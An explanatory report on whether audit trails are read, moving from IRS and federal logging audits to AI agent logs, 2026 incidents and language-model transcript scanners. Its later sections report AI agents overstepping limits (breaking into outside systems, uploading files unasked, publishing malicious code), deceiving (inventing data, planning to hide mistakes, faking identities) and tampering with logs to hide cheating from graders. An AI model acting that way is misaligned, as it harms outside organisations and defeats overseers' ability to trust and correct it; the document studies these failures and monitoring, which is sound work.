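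TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Ensure the Use of Modernization Applications* (2006) shows the reasons most clearly. The IRS was moving taxpayers' accounts to a new database, the Customer Account Data Engine, which had processed about 1.4 million returns in 2005. The agency monitored attempts by unauthorised people to get in, but not what authorised users did in the database. Only 39 people had direct access, and TIGTA believed this was why the agency saw little need to watch them. Their privileges would have let them steal taxpayers' data with little chance of detection.

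The review therefore had the same weakness as a trail that records only failures. The reviewer read the trail but ignored the authorised users who could do the most damage.

TIGTA had asked the IRS to review the database's trails a year earlier. The agency refused, replying that programmers used those logs to recover the system and diagnose faults, and that the logs did not capture unauthorised access. If the reply was accurate, people used the logs, but not to look for misuse. The IRS kept the logs for only a day or two at that time. By 2006 it kept them for 30 days, as long as storage allowed.

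Other new IRS systems sent their trails to a central store called the Security Audit and Analysis System, which the agency had accepted from its contractor in 2002. Four years later, the managers who were supposed to check their employees' activity were not reviewing the trails, and neither were TIGTA's investigators, who were also meant to use them. The finding is easier to believe because TIGTA's auditors were partly reporting on their own office.

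TIGTA examined more than 3 million audit trail records and found that 48% of the data that IRS policy required was missing or inaccurate. The reports and search functions that reviewers needed did not yet exist, so managers had no practical way to read the trail.

In April 2005 the IRS had nevertheless told a Senate committee that the system was "effectively managing audit trail data". When TIGTA criticised the system that August, the agency replied that it received records daily and that people could access them through queries or reports. Even if this had been entirely true, it would have shown only that the IRS stored the records, not that anyone examined them. In 2006 the agency accepted TIGTA's findings and promised to correct the records by October 2008.

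People did read some of the older audit trails at the IRS. TIGTA used an ageing tool, the Audit Trail Lead Analysis System, to investigate employees who looked at taxpayers' data without permission. The IRS had neglected the new store's other users partly because it needed to replace this tool. On another older system, security staff at nine of ten IRS campuses reviewed the security reports, but most business managers did not investigate the possible violations.

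Later audits found further failures. Nextgov's *IRS fails to scrutinize network activity properly, audit says* (2008) describes network equipment whose logs only one administrator could open. He also created the other administrators' accounts and set their privileges. IRS rules required someone else to review the logs, but no independent person could have read them. FCW's *Watchdog dings IRS for vendor security lapses* (2022) reports an audit that found trails had gone unreviewed for years until a recent security assessment.

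### When collecting improves and reading doesn't

The number of IRS systems sending audit trails to a central store rose from 14 in 2012 to 36 in 2020 and 231 by June 2023, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Improved Audit Trail Collection* (2023). The IRS said it had met the logging requirements on 318 of 319 systems by the end of September 2023.

The new store took in about 25 terabytes of event logs a day. If each record took up 1,000 bytes, which is a generous estimate, that is 25 billion records. At two seconds a record, one person would need about 1.7 million working days to read a single day's logs, so nobody could have expected people to read more than a tiny fraction of them.

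The Compliance Data Warehouse, a large collection of tax data for researchers, was one of the systems that sent its audit trails to the store. In September 2023 it had 1,173 users, of whom 919 could see data that identified individual taxpayers. The IRS required staff to review certain "actionable" events promptly and decide whether to take them further. TIGTA's *Compliance Data Warehouse Security Needs Improvement* (2024) reports that in November 2023 the responsible team was not reviewing any of these events, although the trails had been available since August 2022.

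A manager blamed this gap on a miscommunication between the reviewing team and the warehouse staff. The size of the trail did not cause it. Each side presumably had some reason to think the arrangements were in place, and nothing in the computer system would have corrected them, because the records kept arriving whether or not anybody looked.

The reviewers also had poor tools. They were responsible for 141 tax systems but had to examine events one at a time, because they could not export several events together until May 2024. A script referred to the wrong file name, so between March and July 2023 the store displayed no login records from the warehouse, even though people were using the warehouse. Searches covering more than 90 days also gave incomplete results. The IRS said the 90-day limit helped the system handle the volume of data.

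This is strong evidence that a required review did not take place for at least 15 months, but it doesn't establish that nobody examined the trail. The same team had been reading other records from the warehouse, about users' search queries, since August 2023. It planned to start reviewing the actionable events in March 2024, and TIGTA's later list of open recommendations did not include the one to review them. That suggests the IRS had satisfied TIGTA, though it doesn't establish how well the team reads the events.

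### How inspectors decide that nobody read a log

When auditors find that staff did not review a log, their evidence is often missing paperwork. In 2022 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) asked the IRS for 13 summaries of the audit logs from a security application that the Department of Justice runs for other agencies. According to Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management*, the IRS could not produce seven of them or show in writing that it had replied to the department about them. TIGTA concluded that the agency was "not reviewing the audit logs for suspicious activity on a weekly basis".

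The IRS disputed this. In its response to TIGTA's *Actions Need to Be Taken to Improve the Cyber Security Assessment* (2023), it said that it documented and archived its weekly reviews and included its security officer in them. It had also told the inspectors that a Department of Justice official reviewed all the application's logs and reported suspicious activity.

Inspectors who rely on documents can miss a review by an officer who reads the log carefully but keeps no notes, and can credit one to an officer who signs a form every Monday without opening the log. In this audit, the inspectors also compared one summary with the log itself. The summary listed six users with failed logins, but it gave the wrong access date for one and counted seven failed attempts instead of eight for another. These errors are small, but they mean that someone could read every summary carefully and still not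 get an accurate account of the trail.

The audits also can't provide a percentage for the whole agency, because inspectors tend to examine systems that hold sensitive data or have caused trouble before. When TIGTA checked in 2023 whether records were reaching the central store intact, it sampled seven systems and said the results did not apply to the rest. Three of the seven had records at the source that were missing from the store.

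Generalising from the IRS to other organisations is also risky. Few are inspected as often or have a law aimed specifically at employees who browse their records, so one might expect the IRS to read its trails more carefully than most. If so, its failures are a bad sign for everyone else. But the IRS also had to connect dozens of old systems and handle an enormous volume of data, and a small company with one server might have found the job much easier.

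### What the government-wide figures measure

The figures for the rest of the US government measure something different, namely how far agencies had met event logging requirements. In 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets administrative policy for federal agencies, issued M-21-31, a memorandum on event logging. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) traces the requirements to the SolarWinds incident, in which intruders reached federal agencies through a supplier's software. M-21-31 divided agencies into four tiers. *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how many of 23 civilian agencies were in each tier in August 2023. The table combines GAO's counts with TIGTA's description of the tiers.

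| Tier | Main requirements | Deadline | Agencies at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | The most critical requirements not met, or met only in part | none | 17 |
| 1, basic | Basic log categories, time standards, protection of logs, and central access | August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | More log categories, a standard log structure, and inspection of encrypted data | February 2023 | 0 |
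| 3, advanced | All log categories, automated responses, and monitoring of user behaviour | August 2023 | 3 |

The three agencies that met the final deadline were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*.

None of the tiers measured the share of activity that anyone reviewed, so these numbers don't prove that 20 of 23 agencies ignored their logs. An agency that only partly met the most critical requirements fell into tier 0, even if its staff read every log it had. The advanced tier comes closer to measuring review because it includes monitoring of user behaviour, which normally means that software examines the records.

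The scores were hard to check. The IRS counted 702 separate requirements in the memorandum and could not show TIGTA which of its systems met them. The Treasury first reported the IRS at tier 1 for early 2023. IRS officials called this a clerical error and said the agency had already reached tier 2. TIGTA could not confirm either tier from the agency's documents.

GAO also reported that agencies named a lack of staff as one of three main obstacles to preparing for security incidents, which fits the idea that they had too few people to read the logs. But all 23 agencies had begun installing software that detects suspicious behaviour on individual machines, and 16 reported that it covered at least 80% of their machines. An agency could therefore miss the logging deadline while software was examining activity on most of its computers.

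Agencies were slow to meet the formal requirements. GAO had told 19 agencies to meet them in full, and all 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026. On 22 May that year, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded M-21-31. OMB credited the old memorandum with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but criticised it for making them keep "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility". OMB concluded that this had been neither practical nor worth the cost for most agencies.

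This is the closest thing to an official admission that the government had stored a great deal of data nobody needed to read. But it is weak evidence about whether anyone read the data, because OMB was justifying a policy meant to reduce red tape and contain costs, and it gave no figures for how often agencies had used the data. A log can also go unused for years and then become useful after a break-in.

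The replacement rules require agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. OMB gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, 90 days to publish a detailed design. Agencies must reach the third of four new levels within 320 days of the design's release. That deadline falls in July 2027 if CISA took the full 90 days.

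OMB's new rules call for agencies to monitor these logs in real time, respond promptly to unusual activity, and search for intruders whom the alarms have missed. To reach the third level, an agency's logs must generate useful alerts for at least 70% of the basic requirements, and staff must routinely evaluate and adjust the detection rules. But the levels don't measure what share of the alerts anyone investigates, so an agency could score well with a long queue of unread alerts.

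### What break-ins can and can't prove

A break-in can provide a more direct test, because investigators may later find evidence of it in the log and ask whether anyone had noticed. But not every failure to stop a break-in is a case of an unread log. At Target in 2013, software detected the malware and alerted staff, who did not act on the alarm.

The 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, is a counterexample. The US State Department caught the intruders with a custom rule that searched a log of activity in its mailboxes for suspicious behavior, and staff followed up the result. The designers of audit trails in the 1980s had hoped the records would be used in much this way.

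Many other customers had not paid for that log, so they could not have used the same rule. Their failure to notice the intrusion is therefore not evidence that they neglected their records. In 2024 CISA and Microsoft tried out free advanced logging with a handful of agencies and later extended it to all agencies, Federal News Network reports. This removed one obstacle to reading the records, but agencies still needed rules and people to follow up the alerts.

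Collections of many break-ins are biased towards organisations that didn't review their logs, although they look more persuasive than single cases. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations that each face one intrusion, half review their logs and half don't. Review stops 80% of intrusions before they do serious damage, while luck stops 10% at the organisations that don't review. The organisations that review then suffer 100 serious breaches and the others suffer 450. An investigator who studied all 550 would find that 82% of the victims had not reviewed their logs, compared with 50% of the whole group.

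Some victims also never discover the breach. If 200 of the 450 organisations without reviews never learn of theirs, the investigator sees only 250 of them alongside the 100 that did review, and the share without reviews drops to 71%. Investigators don't know how many breaches remain hidden, so they can't simply correct for this. Companies that sell investigations or detection software compile many of the breach statistics, and they have an interest in drawing attention to neglected logs.

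Not every victim seems to have neglected its records. Staff at the supercomputing centre in Illinois caught most known successful attacks on the same day. Some of those discoveries may not have come from logs, but it would be hard to explain such quick detection if nobody there had been watching.

### How much of the claim survives

Where systems recorded broadly, the evidence is overwhelming that people never read most of the audit records. In 1988, even Sibert's ten machines produced far more than one person could read, and in 2023 the IRS's central store would have needed more than a million readers. This conclusion rests on the amount of data rather than on anyone's testimony. It applies only to human readers, since programs may have examined many of those records.

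There is also good evidence that organisations failed to carry out reviews their own rules required, sometimes for years. The IRS audits document this on several systems between 2000 and 2023, and in some cases the agency agreed. Some reviewers had unusable records or no tools, some could not open the logs, and the team responsible for the data warehouse had misunderstood its job, so better software would not have solved all of these problems.

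The broader claim that nobody ever examined most trails remains unproven. The inspectors' findings begin more than a decade after the rules of the 1980s, so they don't show how the first officers behaved. Those officers had weaker tools, but some had much shorter trails. At a site that recorded as little as Sibert's minimal setting, an officer could have read the trail conscientiously without any record of it surviving.

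A defensible version of the claim is that people never read the great majority of recorded events, and that some organisations left even the events they had selected for review unexamined for months or years.

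## What do AI agent logs record, and who reads them?

An agent log is the stored record of one run of an AI agent, a language model that can act as well as write. During a run, software passes the model's requests to tools such as a web browser or a command line and returns the results, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished.

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. In one, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, an unreleased model had to give the IDs and names of lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres. It found the correct answer with Python, but it also needed a source that its browser could cite, so it uploaded a file to the internet without the user's knowledge. The upload worked, but the attempt to cite the file failed, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță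 AI*.

A full log of that run would look roughly like this, with some details made up:

| Kind of entry | Contents | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer's standing rules and the request for the lakes | People |
| Model output | A note that the file gives each lake's area, so a short program can filter it | The model |
| Tool call | The program, sent to Python | The model |
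| Result | The IDs and names of the lakes | Python |
| Model output | A note that the browser can cite only web pages, so the file should go online | The model |
| Tool call | A command to upload the file to a public site | The model |
| Approval | None, because the settings let the agent use the network without asking | The software running the agent |
| Result | The web address of the uploaded copy | The public site |
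| Model output | The final answer | The model |

An operating system audit trail from the same machine would show Python opening a file and a program connecting to an outside address, both successfully. A reader would have to guess why the file left the machine. The agent log records the reason in plain English just before the upload. An audit trail could not have explained why Dan Devious's travel-expenses program tried to access Nick Naive's mail.

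### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An agent log contains both records of what the agent did and the model's explanations of its actions. The software around the model records tool calls and their results as they happen, much as an operating system records file openings. The model writes the explanations itself so, like an application's records of its own behaviour, they may be inaccurate.

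Another of OpenAI's reports shows why a reader needs both. A model failed to retrieve earnings figures for a California county, so it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source. Someone who read only the final answer would have seen figures attributed to a source, and would have needed the tool results to see that the model never received the real ones.

Sometimes the text a model writes reveals that it is hiding something. When a run gets too long for a model to process at once, the model can write a summary and continue from that. While OpenAI was training a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, some of these summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes. In one case, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed to invent plausible values and to tell the user only if asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries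 it monitored, compared with 0.27% for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra may have concealed less, or it may only have written about concealment less often.

Agents have also tried to alter their logs. In its technical report on a July 2026 break-in by its agents, OpenAI says that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but it may have missed others. Brown's tape drive with a disabled read head was also meant to address log tampering.

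A model's explanation of its actions can be hard to interpret even when it looks honest. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public registry. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

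The log shows that the model wrote those words before it acted, but the argument may not have caused the action. A person who had already decided to go ahead might write the same thing.

### How many readers would the logs need?

Agent logs are easier to understand than operating system records, but each contains much more text. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words an hour. Suppose an agent's log grows by 10,000 words an hour, counting both what the model writes and what its tools return. Keeping up with that one agent would take two-thirds of a reader's time.

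If each of the 50 users at the made-up site ran one agent all day, their logs would come to 4 million words and need 33 readers, a third of the 100 needed for the site's full operating system trail. But one user can start many agents, so the number of logs no longer depends on the number of people at work. A company with 3,000 agents running at once would need 2,000 readers.

The 10,000 words are an assumption, and real logs vary enormously. One reason is repetition. A model usually receives the whole conversation so far each time the software calls it. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds 500 words. The run contains 50,000 words of new text, but a log that stored the full input to every call would hold:

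500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,525,000 words

Software can remove the repeats without losing anything, which would leave a fiftieth as much to read. Sun and AT&T also had to choose whether to remove repeats from their audit records.

The developers' own figures are much larger than the made-up company's. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October 2026, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If that means 200 million transcripts of only 1,000 words each, one person would need about 1.7 million working days to read them.

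OpenAI was using its models to review around 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Much of that data may be files, images or repeated text. If only 1% of the 50 petabytes were distinct prose, at six bytes a word, 2.8 million people would need a year to read it. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, people would still be unable to read everything.

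### Where selection has returned

Companies that deploy agents often record what they do with tracing software, which was designed to show programmers where an application was slow or broken. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation, such as a call to a model or tool. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for trace data, has conventions for what a span about an AI agent should contain.

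By default, these traces leave out the conversation. Developers have to switch on the capture of prompts and replies, according to Greptime (2026), a company that sells a database for such records. One of its example spans, for an agent called support-router, has fields for the agent's name and the kind of operation. A separate event can record the chat history, inputs and outputs, but TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, notes that this event is opt-in and not yet available in every programming language. The conventions may still change, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* gives their status as "Development".

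If message content is switched off, a trace of the lakes run could show that the agent called a model several times and used some tools, and how long each step took. It would omit the request, the reason for the upload and the final answer. The trace would be less useful to an investigator than an operating system trail, which would at least show which file Python opened.

The reasons for leaving text out are familiar from the 1980s. Prompts and replies can be very long, they may contain private information, and sending them to a central store can slow the application. But as with any preselection, nobody can recover the missing text later. A company that turns on content recording and restricts who can see it keeps the text, but has to store more sensitive data.

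Sampling is another form of selection. Tracing software can keep a random share of runs and discard the rest. Anthropic's review of its security tests shows what this would cost. It covered 141,006 runs, and six of them involved unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, and the other two affected one each. If Anthropic had kept a random 10% of its runs, the chance of having at least one of the six would have been:

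1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 47%

The chance of having evidence of all three incidents would have been about 1 in 290. Some tools wait until each run has finished and keep only the runs that failed or took too long, which has the same weakness as recording only failures. The lakes run ended with the correct answer, so this rule might well have discarded it.

A company that keeps logs only briefly can also delete them before it knows to look. OpenAI found one of its agents' break-ins up to 55 days after it happened, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could have had no logs of it left to search. OpenAI evidently keeps some records for much longer, since The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing runs from as far back as November 2025.

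A company that rents a model may also receive only a summary of its reasoning, or none of it. The customer's log would then show the tool call that uploaded the lakes file but not the note explaining it. The model's developer might still have the full text, so the people best able to understand a run may not work for the company responsible for it.

A developer may record everything but examine only part of it. The agents that broke out in July were in research runs, but OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused instead on agents that wrote code for its own staff.

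### What happened in 2026

Several organisations disclosed in 2026 that their agents had acted against outsiders without permission or had hidden their actions. The table lists these events in the order the agents acted. "Learned" means the day the organisation responsible for the agents found out or, if that is unknown, the earliest day by which it is known to have found out.

| Incident | Agents acted | Organisation learned | How it learned | Public | Agent logs existed |
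|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations' systems | from April | 24 July | review of past runs | 30 July | yes |
| OpenAI: exposed key and invented earnings figures | 15 May | 25 May | not stated | mid-September | yes |
| Google: three companies' systems | May | late July | told by the firm that ran the tests | September | probably |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | review of past runs | late September | yes |
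| OpenAI: Hugging Face | mainly 11–13 July | 20 July | security alert, then contact with the victim | 21 July | yes |
| OpenAI: stray instructions in 27 summaries | 18 July | 9 August | not stated | mid-September | yes |
| UK AI Security Institute: open-source project and other targets | 25–28 July | 28 July | security alert | August | yes |

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent retrieved some data that was not public. The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

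An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a machine the agent had used, and matched them with its own platform's records. Someone could skim the list in about ten hours at two seconds an action, but understanding it would take much longer.

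Google's case is less certain. Irregular, a security firm, was testing Google's agent, and it's unclear from the press reports who kept the log. But Google described what the model believed and when it stopped, which would be difficult without a record of the run.

Like other collections of break-ins, the table is a biased sample. It lists only incidents that somebody discovered and made public, so the true delays could be worse. The organisations listed were also among the few that had publicly said they were searching their old logs.

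### Late discovery and late disclosure

These cases involved two separate delays, which several newspapers treated as one story about AI companies being slow to admit to them. The first, time to discovery, runs from the agent's action to the moment the responsible organisation learns of it, and can give some indication of how well the organisation reads its logs. The second, between learning of the action and publishing it, depends on lawyers, investigations and company policy, and has little to do with reading logs.

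Anthropic was slow to discover its incidents but disclosed them quickly. At least 12 weeks passed between the earliest ones, in April, and 24 July, but the company published its account six days later. Google was slow both to discover and to disclose the May incidents. It learned of them when Irregular told the affected AI companies in late July, and confirmed them in September, after a newspaper report. Google said it had no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That reason doesn't suggest that Google had failed to read anything between July and September.

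In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the break-in and another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent the warning at 2.42 am to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked that mailbox once a day, and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and agreed that this had been a mistake.

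OpenAI has since promised to publish some incidents within six business days and others within 12. But according to news reports that an Australian official quoted in an email, the six-day limit applies to incidents that are "ready for disclosure". A company could meet that deadline and still take months to find an incident in its logs.

### Does late discovery mean that nobody read the logs?

The Hugging Face case looks at first like a failure to read logs. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later, it realised that its agents were probably responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials the agents had taken and learned that they had already been revoked.

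But people at OpenAI had looked into related activity several times before the break-in. OpenAI gives this sequence:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a security test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
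- On 5 July, another alert led responders to evidence that agents had taken over an internal system. They shut that system down, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents.
- On 7 July, the security tests resumed. The main break-in began four days later.

OpenAI recorded the activity, retained the records and examined some of them, which completed the first two of the five steps from recording an action to dealing with it, and at least part of the third. It then failed to recognise how serious the activity was and to act on it. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the agents' own text anyone read during these weeks, so the transcripts may have gone mostly unread. A later outside analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked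 Hugging Face* (2026) points out, so it could not settle what happened in May and June.

Anthropic's case is closer to an unread log. The company began its review on 23 July, stopped its security tests the same day after finding suspicious transcripts, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence was already in the logs, some of it since April, but Anthropic didn't find it until it had a specific question to investigate. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

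The words "more thoroughly" suggest that somebody had already read some of the logs, but casual reading would almost certainly have missed the incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A person who opened 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking one of the six. Before July, Anthropic had no reason to search for runs that had reached the internet, because it believed that none could. OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier had given it a reason to look.

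At least some of the victims had records too. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Services Australia went through its own logs in September to check OpenAI's account, and Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered without the email. An intrusion that leaves traces in both the agent's log and the victim's log gives two organisations a chance to notice it, but in these cases neither did at the time.

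Some evidence suggests that discovery can be much quicker. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and tests, and that an alarm went off if they used the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours. By comparison, nearly three months passed between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. The quicker warning is only one case, however, and was described by the company under criticism.

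### The 122 runs that people examined closely

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a much smaller set of logs. In July 2026 it gave seven models a security challenge and ran it 122 times. The *Incident Report* describes what AISI found when it reviewed all the runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to analyse them by hand.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations that the test did not allow. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package in Anthropic's test, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

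By reading the logs closely, AISI learned details that no alarm would have supplied. It found that the agent had researched the maintainers, edited its earlier public activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI also found that one agent had left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A reader would have to compare several logs to see that connection.

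AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far gives a mixed picture. The agent's written reasoning was available, so this uncertainty is better evidence of the limits of agent logs than a case where nobody had read them.

AISI also discovered its problem through an alarm. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. But some of the activity had started three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the test as it ran. AISI has since begun checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

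In both the Hugging Face and AISI cases, conventional security records led to the discovery. The alarm came from unusual use of internal accounts at OpenAI and from network traffic at AISI. The agents' logs then showed what had happened. It would therefore be a mistake for a company to drop its older audit trails just because agent logs are easier to read.

Few organisations could give all their logs this much attention. If five people needed a week to go through AISI's 122 runs, they would need about 22 years at the same pace to go through the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review. They would also find much less per run. About one in 12 of AISI's runs contained unauthorised action, a higher rate partly because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted a wider range of behaviour.

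### How often do companies read their agents' logs?

No published survey appears to measure how often companies that deploy agents read the logs, or what share of runs they review. Existing figures cover related habits, mostly at the companies that build the models.

The closest evidence on who reads agent logs is usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users can approve each of its actions or turn on automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users choose automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. In the longest-running sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

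These figures describe supervision while the agent is working. A user who interrupts has noticed something, which may be a better safeguard than clicking "yes" to every request. But if the agent logs 10,000 words an hour, as assumed, a 45-minute stretch adds 7,500 words to the log, which would take half an hour to read. The data don't show whether anyone reads the log afterward.

A log entry that shows only "approved" is also weak evidence that a person considered the action. The user may have approved it without reading it, or switched approval off for the whole session. In some products, another model makes the decision. For example, OpenAI's programming agent has a mode in which a second model examines risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user.

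People do read some of what agents produce, particularly code. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This suggests staff were still trying to check the work but struggling to keep up. But the finished code is only the last entry in a log. A reviewer who checked only the lakes answer, which was correct, would not have learned about the upload.

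The large reviews of 2026 were mostly reactions to a known break-in. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in during the review that followed the same incident. Both companies had kept the text of their agents' runs and had the staff and computing power to search it. A smaller company that rents an agent and leaves its tracing software on the default settings may have neither the text nor the means to search it. If it suspected a break-in, it might find little more in the log than the names of the tools the agent had used.

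## Can language models do the reading?

A company that has kept the full text of its agents' runs can have a language model read it, which is the strongest reason to expect that agent logs will be read more than the old audit trails were. The detection programs of 1988 could count failed logins but could not judge what a user was trying to do. A language model can read the user's request, the agent's command and the agent's explanation together and assess whether they are consistent.

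A rule that flagged every upload would catch the agent that uploaded a file about lakes to the internet in order to cite it, but it would also flag every upload that users had asked for. A language model can check more narrowly, such as for anything the agent published without the user's approval. It might also have helped Nick Naive, because it could infer that a travel-expenses program has no reason to open mail without being given a list of the files the program needs.

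A single study can produce more text than people can read. In an early analysis, AISI ran agents based on nine models on 71 security tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. If they averaged 30 pages and a person read a page in two minutes, one reader would need about 800 working days. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run so many tests that it considered manual review of every transcript infeasible, so it used language models to check whether the tested models had cheated. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, this helped it find and fix cases of cheating.

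### From a long run to a short list

Suppose that an agent has worked all day and its log has grown to 80,000 words. A typical system would deal with the log like this:

1. Split the run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so software cuts a long log into pieces that fit.
2. Score each piece. The model answers a set question, such as "Did the agent send data anywhere without approval?" It returns a score from 1 to 5, a short explanation, and the position of the entry that led to the score.
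3. Rank the runs. Software gives each run the highest score of any of its pieces and sorts the list.
4. Pass the top of the list to a person, who reads the marked entries and decides whether anything went wrong.
5. Keep the raw log, as in any post-selection, so that the person can check the model's explanation and somebody else can ask a new question later.

Splitting a log can itself cause mistakes. If the user approves an upload in the first piece and the agent carries it out in the fourth, a model that reads only the fourth can't tell that the upload was allowed. Designers can attach the user's request and a summary of the earlier pieces to each new one, but the model's judgement then depends on how good the summary is.

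### The tools

Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce, searches, summarises and groups agent transcripts. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* says such a tool is needed because a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a two-part procedure in which a model reads each transcript, for example to check whether the agent tried to open files that didn't exist, and a later step groups the failures by cause. This suits a developer who wants to know what usually goes wrong, but a rare theft might end up in a group by itself.

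Docent can also turn a rough description of a behaviour into a detailed rubric for the model to follow. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a Transluce researcher says this is harder than it sounds, because even people disagree about, for example, what counts as sycophancy.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is a similar tool that can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. It offers both language-model scanners and simpler ones that match text patterns. An example in AISI's documentation searches an agent's messages for the words "password", "secret" and "token". A security officer in 1988 would have recognised this kind of rule. It would also raise familiar false alarms, because an agent working on language models often writes "token" for innocent reasons.

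Both kinds of scanner need testing. AISI advises users to compare a sample of the results with human readers' judgements. One reader is enough for a factual question, such as whether the agent wrote valid code, but a question about harm may need several, because readers may disagree. A general accuracy figure for Docent or Inspect Scout would mean little, because each new question creates a new detector with its own error rates.

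### How three people went through 1,300 transcripts

The Hugging Face incident was a severe test of whether models can read at scale. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026) describe how they tried to work out what OpenAI's agents had done.

The agents had used part of a software store as a message board. OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from it, most of them fragments of files. Software pieced the fragments together, leaving about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages from roughly 1,200 agents. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs, including their reasoning.

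At ten seconds per message, three people could have skimmed all 63,000 in a total of 175 hours, or a little over seven working days per person. But the agents wrote in a dense shorthand of capitals and abbreviations, and the investigators found the messages hard to understand without knowing what the writer had been doing. That information was in the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person would need almost a century of working days to read them all.

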